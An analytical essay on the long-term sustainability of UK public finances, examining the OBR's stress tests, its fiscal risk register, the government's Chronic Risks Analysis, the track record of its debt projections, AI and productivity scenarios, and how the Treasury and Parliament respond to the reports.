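The first step assumes that the government never carries out its planned tightening. Debt then moves onto an unsustainable path in the early 2030s rather than the late 2040s. The primary balance is 2.9 per cent of GDP worse than in the baseline every year for 45 years. By the fiscal gap formula, this adds about 156 points (2.9 × 53.9) to final debt. The rest of the 190-point increase includes debt built up before 2030-31 and the interest on it.

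The second step adds a major shock every nine years, each raising debt by about 10 per cent of GDP. Over 45 years, five such shocks add about 50 points. The OBR appears to count the interest on this extra debt only in its third step. With the 0.8-point gap between interest and growth used earlier, that interest would add roughly another 8 points. On these figures, failing to carry out a single five-year plan adds nearly four times as much debt as all five shocks.

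That comparison depends on the size of the shocks, and 10 points looks mild by recent British standards. According to the OBR's 2025 report, debt rose by 29 per cent of GDP in two years around the financial crisis and by 16 per cent in two years around the pandemic. Together, the two episodes added almost as much debt as the stress test allows for in the next half-century. The OBR bases its assumption on longer and wider experience, including a 2016 study of fiscal risks by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). There is a case for this, because most advanced economies got through the second half of the twentieth century without a shock on the scale of 2008 or 2020.

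Other international evidence suggests that the assumption is not especially pessimistic. In 2021 the OBR cited a review of debt projections for 147 countries by the IMF and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting company. The projections underestimated debt five years ahead by an average of about 10 per cent of GDP. In advanced economies, the errors were associated with recessions that nobody had forecast.

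### When interest rates respond to debt

The third step lets the interest rate rise with debt. The OBR estimates the response with an overlapping generations model, which simulates how households of different ages decide how much to work, spend and save. In the version it uses here, the interest rate settles where domestic saving equals investment. When the government borrows more, it takes up savings that companies would otherwise have invested in machines and buildings. Capital becomes scarcer, and interest rates rise until households save more.

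In the model, debt at 300 per cent of GDP makes the interest rate 2.2 percentage points higher than if debt had stayed at its present level. Debt at 540 per cent makes it 5.5 points higher, at 9.6 per cent instead of 4.1. Each additional 100 points of debt raises the rate by a little over 1 point.

In the second case, the interest rate exceeds the growth rate by 6 points. To keep debt steady at 540 per cent of GDP, a government would need a primary surplus of about 31 per cent of GDP, or three-quarters of the revenue the OBR projects. With the baseline's half-point gap, it would need a surplus of less than 3 per cent.

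The calculation probably understates the problem in two ways. First, an interest rate of 9.6 per cent corresponds to debt of 540 per cent of GDP, but paying that rate would push debt well beyond 540 per cent and so raise the rate again. The OBR seems to account for this feedback only once. Second, the published debt paths leave out the damage that debt does to the economy. In the same model, debt of 300 per cent of GDP lowers GDP per person by 14 per cent compared with stable debt, because companies invest less.

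The result may instead be too high, mainly because foreigners also buy British government bonds, which could hold the interest rate down. The OBR replies that debt is rising in most advanced economies, so foreign savings may become scarcer too. It also expects foreign investors to be more sensitive to the amount of new borrowing than the British pension funds they are replacing.

### Choosing the shock

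The three additions deal with average shocks, whereas a stress test in the narrower sense estimates how one particular crisis would affect the public finances. The OBR's first *Fiscal risks report* (2017) used a severe recession scenario that the Bank of England had designed to test whether commercial banks could survive one. For its 2019 report, the OBR used an IMF scenario in which Britain left the European Union without a deal. Using another institution's scenario saves work and makes it harder for critics to accuse the OBR of inventing a convenient crisis.

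In a 2022 scenario, the OBR supposed that a cyber-attack disabled critical national infrastructure and caused a short recession, with GDP 1.6 per cent lower in the year of the attack. Government borrowing rose by 1.1 per cent of GDP. About half of the increase was due to spending on the emergency response and system repairs, and the other half was due to the weaker economy, including lost tax revenue. Most of the effect disappeared after a year.

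The 2017 test showed debt rising by about as much as the OBR later expected from the pandemic, roughly 30 per cent of GDP, but through a different combination of shocks. The OBR concludes that exploring large shocks is useful even when nobody can predict which one will come, though it admits that modelling a pandemic would have been even more useful.

In its 2021 report, the OBR replaced this kind of test with longer studies of the pandemic, climate change and the cost of government debt. The debt study included an extreme scenario of "lost investor confidence" in the British government. The overlapping generations model cannot produce such an event, because its interest rate rises smoothly as debt grows. Real lenders can suddenly refuse to lend, partly because each worries about what the others will do.

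Whether they do so depends on the kind of shock as well as the level of debt. In a worldwide crisis, investors look for safe assets, and after some instability in March 2020 they treated British bonds as safe. If a crisis hits Britain alone, they can move their money elsewhere, and the government's borrowing costs rise just when it needs to borrow more. By 2021 the government was also more exposed to higher interest rates. The OBR calculated that a rise of one percentage point would cost six times as much in its first year as it would have just before the financial crisis.

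In 2022 the OBR tested a combination of higher defence spending, cyber-attacks and a global trade war, which it presented as a "low-probability, high-impact" case. Three years later, it reported that all three had happened in some form. They were milder than in the test, in which average tariffs on goods rose by 25.6 percentage points worldwide and borrowing was eventually 2.3 per cent of GDP higher. Even so, the episode is a reason to pay more attention to a stress test's estimate of cost than to its estimate of likelihood.

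### Promises to pay if something goes wrong

Governments also take on risks that debt statistics leave out. A contingent liability is a promise to pay if a particular event happens, such as a guarantee that the state will repay a bank if a borrower can't. Ministers can use these promises to support a company or an industry without immediately affecting the deficit. During the pandemic the British government guaranteed about half of all lending to small and medium-sized businesses. In 2021 the OBR assumed that taxpayers would cover about a third of the value of the loans.

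UK Government Investments, the state's corporate finance specialist, estimates Britain's contingent liabilities at about £250 billion. It expects only £16 billion of them to expire in the next five years. The long-term liabilities are more worrying, especially dismantling nuclear plants, which it expects to cost £115 billion, mostly more than 30 years from now.

The government may have to take on liabilities it never promised to cover. If a large water company failed, for example, the government could hardly let the water supply stop. The OBR estimates that taking all the water companies into the public sector could add £78 billion, or 2.8 per cent of GDP, to the government's net financial liabilities. Taking in housing associations, the non-profit bodies that let homes at low rents, could add £99 billion. The government would also acquire the pipes and houses, but the debt measure in its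 fiscal rules doesn't count them.

Guarantees complicate stress tests because claims on them tend to arrive at the same time. A single borrower may default through bad luck, but a deep recession causes thousands of defaults at once and also reduces the tax revenue the government would use to pay the claims.

### Inside the OBR's risk register

The OBR has kept a register since 2017 and published the latest version in July 2025, with 50 risks in three groups:

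- Shocks are sudden events that cause large costs, such as a jump in energy prices or a cyber-attack.
- Longer-term trends gradually weaken the public finances, for instance through an ageing population, slow productivity growth or a shrinking tax base.
- Policy risks come from the government's own behaviour, such as promises it hasn't costed or spending plans it is unlikely to keep.

The third group is unusual because few official bodies list their own government's habits as a risk. One entry is that governments tend to spend the extra money when forecasts improve but borrow more when they get worse. Since 2010, governments have only five times tightened policy enough to offset all the extra borrowing from a worse forecast.

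Each entry describes a risk, gives the OBR's assessment of its size and likelihood, and records any change since the previous edition. In 2021 the OBR measured size by the effect on net debt, in three bands from low to high, and sorted likelihood into five bands from very low to very high. It rated the medium term and the long term separately because a risk can be minor over five years but serious over fifty. It did not quantify some risks, including major wars. The OBR's small governing committee sets the ratings by judgement, guided partly by scenarios.

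The OBR had to decide whether a trend it already expects can count as a risk, a problem that anyone compiling a register of slow-building risks would face. People usually define a risk as a possible departure from the forecast. But the OBR's baseline already assumes that health spending will rise steeply, so that definition would exclude it. The OBR therefore uses the usual definition only for the medium term. For the long term, it counts anything that threatens sustainability, including trends it expects.

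The table shows how the register changed between July 2023 and July 2025. The numbers add up to more than 50 because the OBR counts some medium-term and long-term effects separately, and because the resolved risk is no longer on the register.

| Change since 2023 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Increased | 12 |
| Added | 3 |
| Happened, but could continue or recur | 11 |
| Unchanged | 20 |
| Decreased | 9 |
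| Resolved | 1 |

The OBR rates 70 per cent of the ten risks that decreased or were resolved as low-impact, while about 60 per cent of the quantifiable risks that increased, happened or joined the list have a medium or high impact. Simply counting rises and falls would therefore make the trend look better than it was.

Health spending is a good example of a slow-building entry. In summary, the OBR's 2025 assessment is as follows.

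| Item | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Risk | Health spending grows faster than the economy |
| Group | Longer-term trends |
| Causes | Ageing, rising incomes, low productivity in health care, more chronic illness |
| Possible size | From 7.9 per cent of GDP in 2024-25 to 14.5 per cent in the 2070s |
| Warning sign | Governments repeatedly add "one-off" money, including £6.2 billion for 2023-24 and £8 billion for 2024-25 |
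| Present handling | The health service's day-to-day budget grows by 3.0 per cent a year after inflation until 2028-29, compared with 3.6 per cent in the OBR's 2024 projection |
| What would make it unsustainable | Governments meet the demand without raising taxes or cutting other spending |

The OBR can describe this pressure and update the figures, but it has no power to set a level of health spending at which ministers must act.

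### The Chronic Risks Analysis

On the day that the OBR published this register, the UK Government published a broader register of slow-building risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025). It covers 26 long-term challenges, including climate change, antibiotic resistance, disinformation and skills shortages. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government policy, wrote it with the Government Office for Science. It accompanies the older National Risk Register, which deals with emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks. The government calls the analysis its first assessment designed specifically for medium- and long-term risks.

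The two registers use different methods. The Chronic Risks Analysis does not rate likelihood, on the grounds that such ratings work poorly for problems that are already under way and affect many parts of society. Each entry instead gives current evidence, examples of who or what is vulnerable, existing measures, possible futures and links to other risks. The analysis draws on published research and on workshops where experts imagined how each risk might develop.

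They also mapped which risks make others worse, something the OBR's register does not do systematically. For example, the dominance of global technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two other chronic risks affect it. Reducing other risks would therefore do little to reduce this one, so the government would have to tackle it directly.

Artificial intelligence has its own entry, which focuses on the most capable systems. The UK Government warns that AI could develop faster than safety measures, help criminals and hostile states, spread disinformation and make biased decisions. AI could also displace workers and reduce income tax revenue, and the authors call it crucial to monitor the effect on employment. They are unsure how many jobs will disappear and think businesses may use AI more to assist workers than to replace them.

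The entry does not mention a gradual loss of human influence, but parts of that risk appear elsewhere in the analysis. The discussion of the dominance of technology companies suggests that a few firms could threaten to leave the country unless governments gave them low taxes and light regulation, which would weaken government control. Disinformation and skills shortages have separate entries. A reader could trace the links between these risks, but nobody has assessed their combined effect on how much influence people have.

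The absence of ratings also makes change harder to track. The OBR can report that 12 risks have increased, but the Chronic Risks Analysis contains no scores for a later edition to compare against. The government plans a new edition before the end of the present Parliament, but it describes the first as a snapshot and says the measures listed there may not be current policy. One of the 26 entries, on end-to-end encryption (which lets only the sender and recipient read a message), has no published assessment because the government is still reviewing it.

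The Government Office for Science later published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which partly makes up for the missing numbers on AI by giving policymakers five possible futures to test their plans against. These range from slower progress than expected to rapid growth with widespread job losses and severe risks, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). But the scenarios reach only four years ahead, which is short for a risk that may build up over decades.

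### How registers fail

Registers tend to accumulate entries that are never closed. The OBR started its 2021 review with 97 risks and judged that only three had been resolved. It removed another 21 because it could not quantify them, had replaced them with newer analysis or had merged them with other entries. After additions, the register held 87. Another round of merging in 2023 helped bring it down to its present 50. Most of the reduction since 2019 therefore came from editing, and someone who saw only the totals might think the public finances had become safer.

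An open entry is not always a sign of failure, since no government can stop the population ageing. The OBR marks some risks as having happened but keeps them on the list. This is more informative than closing them, but it can make repeated failure look routine. Between 2010 and 2024, for example, the average spending review raised departments' annual budgets by £20.5 billion above earlier plans. The OBR had listed this risk for years when a new government added £57.8 billion a year in October 2024.

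A high risk rating may also lead to no action. A pandemic was at the top of the government's National Risk Register in 2015, yet advanced economies had cut spending on preventive health programmes after the financial crisis. The OBR also missed the warning, and its first two reports identified more than 90 fiscal risks without examining a pandemic in any detail. In another case, the OBR noted in 2021 that governments tended to give in to pressure to reverse welfare cuts. In 2025 the government abandoned planned changes to disability benefits that the OBR had already included in its forecast.

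Sometimes a government responds to a risk by postponing it. English councils have built up large deficits on support for children with special educational needs, and a temporary rule lets them leave these out when they balance their budgets. The OBR expected the total to reach £4.6 billion by March 2026. Without the rule, 43 per cent of the councils might have had to declare themselves effectively bankrupt. In June 2025 the government extended the rule to 2027-28 without saying who would eventually pay.

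The most serious weakness is that registers list risks separately when many of them have the same cause. If two risks each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of both is 1 per cent if they are unrelated, but 10 per cent if a single event would trigger both. The pandemic affected 38 of the 97 risks on the OBR's list, including about two-thirds of those to public spending, so anyone who had planned for them one at a time would have set aside far too little.

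### What the OBR and the government have tried

Combined stress tests address this last problem most directly, and the links in the Chronic Risks Analysis serve a similar purpose. In 2021 the OBR also planned to simulate the effects on the economy of many random sequences of shocks like those of the past. Such simulations would show how often bad outcomes coincide if the future resembles the past, but they would not include a kind of crisis that has never happened.

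A "fiscal lock" introduced in 2024 requires an OBR forecast to accompany any policy change worth more than 1 per cent of GDP. The government has also committed to regular multi-year spending plans and an annual report on contingent liabilities. These changes led the OBR to lower its assessment of the risk from large unplanned announcements. But ministers can still announce measures that are too small or too far in the future for the lock to apply. In June 2025 they restored winter fuel payments for many pensioners outside any budget, at a cost of about £1.2 billion a year.

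No register will include every crisis, so governments also need protection against risks that nobody has listed. The OBR suggested in 2021 that the most valuable protection may be the ability to borrow large sums quickly, which a government preserves by keeping its debt low in normal years. However, money used to reduce debt cannot be spent on preventing the next pandemic or flood, and prevention often costs much less than the damage.

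## How far the projections can be trusted

The OBR's 2024 and 2026 projections give similar figures for debt in the final year, 2075-76, at 294 and 300 per cent of GDP respectively. The OBR later extended the 2024 projection by two years to allow this comparison. In an annex, it shows that the figures are close because large changes in both directions nearly cancelled out.

| Change between the 2024 and 2026 reports | Effect on debt in 2075-76, percentage points of GDP |
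|---|---|
| New population projections | +71 |
| Government policy commitments | +45 |
| New age profiles for tax and spending | −63 |
| New forecast for the years to 2030-31 | −39 |
| Other modelling changes | −7 |
| **Total (differs slightly because of rounding)** | **+7** |

If the OBR had made every change except the new age profiles, it would have published a figure of about 363 per cent. Two similar headline figures in a row are therefore poor evidence that either is accurate.

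Only some of the changes reflect new information about Britain. The ONS now expects about 10 million fewer people in the mid-2070s than it did two years earlier, with more very old people relative to workers. Ministers decided the policy changes, and the defence commitment alone adds 41 points. The better starting point depends on a tightening that the government has planned but not delivered. The OBR produces the age profiles itself. In newer data, people pay more of their tax later in life, and the OBR also chose to apply the profiles to more taxes than before.

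### The record since 2011

The OBR has published eleven sets of long-term projections. The table shows the headline figures from seven of them, leaving out those of 2014, 2015, 2020 and 2022.

| Report | Debt at the end of the projection, per cent of GDP | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 107 | 2060-61 |
| 2012 | 89 | 2061-62 |
| 2013 | 99 | 2062-63 |
| January 2017 | 234 | 2066-67 |
| 2018 | 283 | 2067-68 |
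| 2024 | Over 270 | Early 2070s |
| 2026 | 300 | 2075-76 |

Later end dates explain part of the rise in projected debt. Debt grows fastest at the end of a projection, so extending the 2024 projection by two years added roughly 20 percentage points. Comparing the same year across reports is fairer. For 2060-61, the OBR projected debt of 107 per cent of GDP in 2011 and about 200 per cent in January 2017, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2017). The 2026 projection implies about 180 per cent for that year, so the outlook worsened sharply between 2011 and 2017 and has improved slightly since.

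Health costs were the main reason for the jump in 2017. The OBR's *Fiscal sustainability report* (2017) was the first to include in its central projection health cost pressures beyond those from ageing and rising incomes. The OBR assumed that these pressures would raise annual growth in health spending by 1 percentage point in the long run, and by more until 2036-37. CBO used the same long-run rate, according to VoxEU's *Health spending*.

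The OBR projected that annual non-interest spending would rise by 8 per cent of GDP by 2066-67, or £156 billion in the money of the time. About £88 billion of that, or 4.5 per cent of GDP, came from the new health assumptions, according to Sharecast's *UK health spending 'unsustainable' unless policy changes*. If this extra health spending built up evenly over 45 years, it would add about 100 percentage points of GDP to debt before interest. Weaker productivity forecasts and higher planned spending on public services also made the outlook worse.

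The OBR had known about this pressure for years. Its earlier reports included a separate calculation showing that the fiscal problem would be much larger if productivity grew more slowly in health care than elsewhere. In 2017 the OBR reviewed the evidence and moved a similar assumption into the headline figure. Readers who had seen the separate calculation would have been less surprised.

The next increase had a different cause, an unfunded promise rather than bad forecasting. In June 2018 the prime minister announced a large rise in health spending without saying how the government would pay for it. The OBR asked the Treasury, which said only that it would announce the details later. According to the OBR's *Fiscal sustainability report* (2018), the announcement more than explains why the outlook worsened after 2017, and matching tax rises or spending cuts elsewhere would have left the outlook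 little changed.

American projections have also been fairly stable in total. In January 2017 the British government quoted a projection that American debt would reach 141 per cent of GDP in 2046. CBO's figures from February 2026 imply roughly 145 per cent for the same year. As in Britain, the difference may be small only because larger changes offset each other.

### Forecasts and projections

A fifty-year debt projection cannot be judged by its accuracy, as a forecast can, because the people who produce it expect policy to change. The OBR said in 2018, in a passage quoted by the Jersey Evening Post, that policy "would need to change long before this date". If a government raised taxes in response to the projection, debt would end up lower than projected because the report had been useful.

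The baseline is not the OBR's best guess of what would happen under unchanged policy. Tom Josephs, one of the two members of the OBR's governing committee, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee in July 2026 that the scenario with regular economic shocks was "a more plausible central scenario" than the baseline (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

The early years of old projections can already be compared with what happened, and the record is poor. In 2012 the OBR expected debt to fall to 57 per cent of GDP in the mid-2020s and then rise to 89 per cent by 2061-62 (City A.M.'s *UK long term budget unviable says OBR*). Debt was about 94 per cent in 2025-26, already above the level projected for 2061-62. The 2013 projection, in which debt fell to 66 per cent in the early 2030s, also looks far too low (City A.M.'s *Public sector net debt will hit 99 per cent of GDP*).

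The main causes of these misses were economic shocks, which the baseline leaves out, and governments' failure to carry out the tightening they had planned. Ageing was not a cause. The 2026 baseline has the same two weaknesses, so its projections for the early decades are more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic.

### What can be checked

The assumptions behind a projection can be tested one at a time, and some have held up much better than others.

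Population is the most predictable part of the projections, but changing migration assumptions also made it the source of their largest revision in two years. The number of older people is the safest projection because everyone who will be 70 in 2050 is already alive. David Miles, a member of the OBR's governing committee, told the Lords that this part of the population is quite predictable. The number of workers is much less certain because it depends on migration. The OBR's 2017 report assumed long-run net immigration of 185,000 a year, its 2024 report assumed 340,000, and its 2026 report assumes 230,000. In the 2018 and 2024 projections the population grew for the whole fifty years, while in those of 2022 and 2026 it peaked and then fell.

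The productivity assumptions have the worst record. The OBR cut its assumption for long-run growth to 2.0 per cent a year in 2017 and kept it there in 2018, according to its *Productivity growth in the long-term*. It assumed an average of 1.5 per cent in 2024 and 1.4 per cent in 2026. Actual growth since the financial crisis has been about 0.5 per cent a year. Over fifty years, growth of 2.0 per cent a year would multiply output per hour by 2.7, while growth of 1.4 per cent would only double it. The repeated downgrades suggest that the OBR has been too optimistic, though one long slump does not show how fast productivity will grow over the next fifty years.

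Spending at each age has been more stable. Until recently the OBR used age profiles that researchers had estimated in the mid-2000s. When it replaced them, the pattern of total spending by age was very similar, with slightly more going to people of working age. Tax payments had shifted towards older ages because people now work longer. The new profiles took 63 points off projected debt, so an organisation that relies on data of this kind should update them more than once in twenty years.

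Even a cost set by a formula can be hard to project. Under the "triple lock", the British government raises the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent. The more earnings and inflation fluctuate, the faster pensions rise relative to earnings. The OBR bases its estimate of this effect on the period since 1990. Using only the more volatile years since 2010 would add 1.5 to 2 per cent of GDP to projected annual spending in the long run, according to Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff.

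The ranking of pressures is easier to trust than their projected size. The OBR put health and pensions at the top in 2017, 2018 and 2026. The smaller pressures have changed. The OBR highlighted falling revenue from oil, gas and transport taxes in an earlier report, while defence became a major pressure only in 2026.

### When the total is right by luck

A projection can also be nearly right for the wrong reasons. In July 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, the OBR published three scenarios for the following five years. One assumed a quick recovery, the central one assumed a slower recovery with some lasting damage, and the third assumed a still slower recovery. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares these scenarios with what happened.

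Real GDP stayed between the central and optimistic scenarios. Borrowing in 2024-25 was 5.2 per cent of GDP, close to the central scenario's figure of about 5 per cent. But spending was £216 billion higher than in that scenario, and tax and other receipts were £180 billion higher. Inflation raised both, as prices rose by 24 per cent over the five years, compared with the 8 per cent the OBR had expected.

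The OBR's later forecasts for the same year were less accurate, although it had far more information by then. In March 2024, only a year ahead, it expected borrowing of 3.1 per cent of GDP. The 2020 scenario was closer because its errors offset each other, so the comparison does not show that forecasts made five years ahead are more reliable than those made one year ahead.

The review also shows how a range of scenarios can be too narrow. The three scenarios differed in how badly the pandemic damaged the economy, which was the obvious uncertainty in 2020, but all had the same path for inflation. The OBR could have tested higher inflation without knowing what might cause it, even though it could not have foreseen the war in Ukraine and the rise in energy prices that followed.

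### Mistakes in the calculation

Some projections are wrong because of mistakes in producing them, not just because the future is uncertain. The Scottish Fiscal Commission, an independent body that makes official forecasts for Scotland's budget, published projections to 2074-75 in April 2025 and had to correct them in December. Its main measure is the annual budget gap, the difference between the Scottish Government's projected funding and its projected spending. The correction raised the average gap in the baseline from 1.2 to 4.1 per cent, according to the Commission's *Error Correction Notice* (2025).

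Staff entered the British government's spending plans for 2025-26 from the wrong table after the format of the source document changed. This distorted the estimate of Scotland's grant from London in every year of the projection. In a second scenario, in which the British government tightens its own budget, they also adjusted for inflation from the wrong year. Extensive checks before publication missed both mistakes.

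| Baseline budget gap, per cent | 2030-31 | 2050-51 | 2074-75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| December 2025 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

In the original baseline the gap nearly closed by the 2070s, whereas in the corrected one it stays at about 5 per cent. The Commission says that the messages of its report are unchanged, because there is still a gap in every year. That understates the change, since a reader could reasonably have drawn different conclusions from the two baselines.

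The Commission otherwise handled the correction well. It published the old and new figures side by side, explained the cause and added a check to the model. It also acknowledged that its measure is very sensitive to the starting point and promised to consult on it. The long delay before the correction is less reassuring. Nobody can wait until 2074 to find an error in a figure for that year, so outsiders need to be able to check the inputs and the model.

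### Could faster growth make action needless?

Productivity is the largest uncertainty. The OBR tests it with two scenarios based on British experience. In the higher one, total factor productivity grows as fast as it did in the three decades before the financial crisis, and in the lower one, as slowly as it has since 2009.

| Scenario | Growth in output per hour, per cent a year | GDP in 2075-76 compared with baseline | Primary deficit in 2075-76, per cent of GDP | Tightening from 2031-32 for debt of 95 per cent, per cent of GDP |
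|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower productivity | 0.2 | 35 per cent lower | 23 | 8.6 |
| Baseline | 1.4 | – | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Higher productivity | 1.8 | 17 per cent higher | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The range of projections is wide partly because of how the OBR treats spending. In both the slow-growth and fast-growth scenarios, public sector pay, pensions and benefits follow earnings, and public investment follows GDP. Other spending is the same in real terms as in the baseline, whatever the size of the economy. The government therefore keeps buying services it can no longer afford if growth is slow, and saves much of the extra revenue if growth is fast. The OBR accepts that both are extreme cases.

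Artificial intelligence could widen the range further. The OBR cites estimates that AI could add from less than 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The studies date from 2024 and 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the top of the range may be too low. Miles told the Lords that productivity growth of about 2.2 per cent a year would keep debt roughly where it is now, provided governments did not spend all the proceeds. Adding the highest AI estimate to the baseline's 1.4 per cent gives 2.2 per cent, although the baseline already includes a modest effect from AI.

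The projections have been revised so often that there is a serious case for a government to wait until it knows more. Tightening by 3.8 per cent of GDP would cost almost as much as the government spends on education, and people today would bear that cost for the sake of later generations who will probably be richer. If AI then made the economy grow quickly, the sacrifice would have been unnecessary, and nobody could give today's pupils and patients the services they had gone without.

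Miles accepts much of this. He told the Lords that there may be quite a high chance that the tightening will prove unnecessary, and that even the OBR's higher scenario could be too pessimistic. But he asked, "do you really want to roll the dice for a future generation"? He called this almost a moral question. If the optimists are wrong, people who are now young or not yet born will have to deal with the debt, and they have no say in the decision.

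His reply is a good reason not to plan on the best outcome, but it does not settle how much people today should pay to protect against a worse one. That depends on how likely fast growth is, and Miles pointed out that two recent Nobel laureates in economics disagree completely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a negligible effect on productivity, while Philippe Aghion expects it to transform living standards.

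Faster growth might also help the public finances much less than advocates of waiting assume, because it barely lowers debt if spending keeps pace with GDP. Even that small improvement depends on interest rates staying the same when growth rises. AI could also reduce tax revenue by shifting income from wages to profits.

The main exception would be faster productivity growth in health care, which could remove the extra cost pressures on health spending. Whether AI will solve the debt problem therefore depends partly on productivity in hospitals as well as in the whole economy.

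Even in the higher productivity scenario, a government would need to tighten by 1.8 per cent of GDP to keep debt at 95 per cent of GDP in 2075-76. It could start with that amount and decide on the rest of the 3.8 per cent as evidence about growth comes in. If growth turned out to be much faster, it could cut taxes or spend more. If growth disappointed, it would have less tightening left to do and would have avoided part of the cost of delay.

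## How governments are made to answer the reports

A government can accept that its debt is heading for 300 per cent of GDP and still change nothing, because no law obliges it to act on a projection. The mildest way to get an answer is to publish the report and question its authors in public. British rules go further and require the Treasury to reply. For one programme, American law requires the president to propose legislation when a projection crosses a threshold. Denmark, the Netherlands and Finland have gone furthest by legislating part of the response in advance, so that pension ages rise with life expectancy.

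### Publication and hearings

On the day the OBR published its 2025 report, the Chancellor (Britain's finance minister), Rachel Reeves, made a written statement to Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025) records that she called the report an important part of how the government manages fiscal risk and said her earlier choices had put the public finances on a sustainable path. The OBR was projecting debt of more than 270 per cent of GDP, but the report's publication did not by itself oblige her to explain the difference between her claim and that projection.

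A report also puts little pressure on ministers if few people notice it. A columnist in City AM's *Something fiscal this way comes* joked that the FRS normally interests only the keenest lovers of spreadsheets. According to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), its five-year forecast of November 2025 drew more than 450,000 website hits, compared with a previous record of 208,000. Much of that interest probably came from a security failure that let outsiders open the forecast before the Chancellor had announced her Budget, after which the OBR's chair resigned. The OBR also reports that the 2025 FRS had more than double the social media reach of the 2024 edition and four times as many likes, but it is hard to know how much that means without the totals.

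The law requires an outside review of the OBR at least every five years. The latest, published in February 2025, was led by Laura van Geest, who used to head the CPB, the Dutch government's independent economic forecaster. She concluded that the OBR had come through five years of crises stronger, and made 11 recommendations. According to the OBR, one group of them was about making its communications inform the national debate more effectively.

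In May 2026, Van Geest told the House of Commons Treasury Committee (*The OBR*, 2026) that the OBR's press releases present growth and the five-year forecast, and that her review had advised adding scenarios, the uncertainty around the figures and an indication of long-term sustainability. She also said that British debate seems to concentrate on whether the government will meet its target five years ahead, usually after its term has ended. A fifty-year projection has no target to meet or miss, which makes it a less attractive news story. The OBR gave long-term sustainability more space in its March 2026 forecast.

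Parliament can draw attention to a report by questioning the people who wrote it. The Lords Economic Affairs Committee had recommended more publicity for the FRS, and it decided to "lead by example" by holding a special session on 21 July 2026, where three OBR witnesses answered questions for an afternoon.

At the session, Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, asked whether the government's medium-term targets encouraged complacency, since debt becomes unsustainable even if ministers meet them. Tom Josephs of the OBR agreed that the present fiscal framework is necessary but not sufficient. Lord Prentis asked for an example of a government that had dealt with a problem on this scale without a crisis forcing it to. Josephs suggested Britain after the Second World War, when debt fell quickly for about three decades. But he attributed the fall to strong growth, low interest rates,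 a growing workforce and shrinking defence budgets, and said Britain has none of these advantages now.

The weakness of the session was that no minister took part, so the Lords could learn what the OBR thinks but not what the government intends to do about it. When Lord Reid asked which tax changes would suit an ageing society, the witnesses had no proposal, and the law prevents the OBR from analysing alternative policies anyway.

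A parliamentary debate on the FRS would make a minister respond to it in public. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* asked the government to make time for one, which suggests that MPs don't routinely debate the report. The committee also wants the OBR to produce a ten-year forecast alongside its five-year one. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, supported this in evidence to the committee, because many policies have effects in years six to ten that a five-year forecast misses. A ten-year forecast would still end before most of the rise in British debt, but ministers would find it harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem.

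### The duty to reply

The Charter for Budget Responsibility requires the Treasury to respond to each FRS. The Treasury answered the July 2023 report in November of that year, the September 2024 report after nine months, and the July 2025 report after four and a half months.

The Treasury published its last two replies on the day of a spending review and the day of a Budget. It had a good reason, because the replies could then include the measures ministers were announcing, but journalists are least likely to read a reply to an old report on those days.

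The first of the two, HM Treasury's *Government Response to the 2024 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025), never states the OBR's debt projection. It mostly lists existing policies, including trade agreements, flood defences and new fiscal rules. The OBR had warned that health spending would outgrow the economy, and the Treasury's answer includes record health spending. That could be sensible if new technology and better prevention eventually make care cheaper, but the Treasury does not estimate how much they would reduce the long-term cost.

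The reply also includes an expected saving of £4.8 billion in 2029-30 from changes to disability and incapacity benefits. Less than a month later, the government removed the main cuts from its welfare bill after a rebellion by its own MPs. The Treasury did not mention this loss in its next reply. This is a gap in the duty, since a government can count savings from a policy that Parliament has not approved and need not correct the record if the policy fails.

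The next reply, HM Treasury's *Government Response to the 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025), contains more new policy. Readers can test it against the OBR's findings. The OBR expected the annual cost of the state pension to rise from 5 per cent of GDP to 7.7 per cent by the early 2070s, as AJ Bell's *UK public finances on 'unsustainable' path* reported. It also found that the triple lock had cost about three times as much as first expected. City AM's *OBR warns unfunded spending to damage UK finances amid ‘daunting’ risks* highlighted the OBR's warning about cyber-attacks on national infrastructure.

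| Finding or risk in the July 2025 report | What the Treasury offered in November 2025 | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel duty revenue falls as drivers switch to electric cars | A new duty on electric vehicles | Measure |
| The state may have to cover private debts it never guaranteed | New guidance and a £15 million fund to reduce such risks | Measure |
| Governments rarely tighten policy enough after a bad forecast | Measures that more than offset the worse forecast from 2029-30, and a larger safety margin | Measure |
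| Demand for government bonds is changing, partly because of pension funds | A consultation on expanding the market for short-term government debt | Review |
| The state pension will cost much more | A review of the pension age and a new Pensions Commission | Review |
| Climate change will damage the economy | Existing plans, and a commitment to explore stronger objectives for adapting to it | Mostly existing policy |
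| Health spending will outgrow the economy | The ten-year health plan and record investment | Existing policy |
| The triple lock costs far more than expected | – | Nothing |
| A cyber-attack could sharply raise borrowing | – | Nothing |

The Treasury acted mainly where it could raise revenue or improve its own procedures. It offered much less on health and pensions, which account for nearly all of the projected rise in spending. Its clearest failure was to say nothing about the triple lock. Labour had promised at the 2024 election to keep it, so ministers had an obvious reason not to abolish it a year later. They could have given that reason and explained how a future government might pay for the promise.

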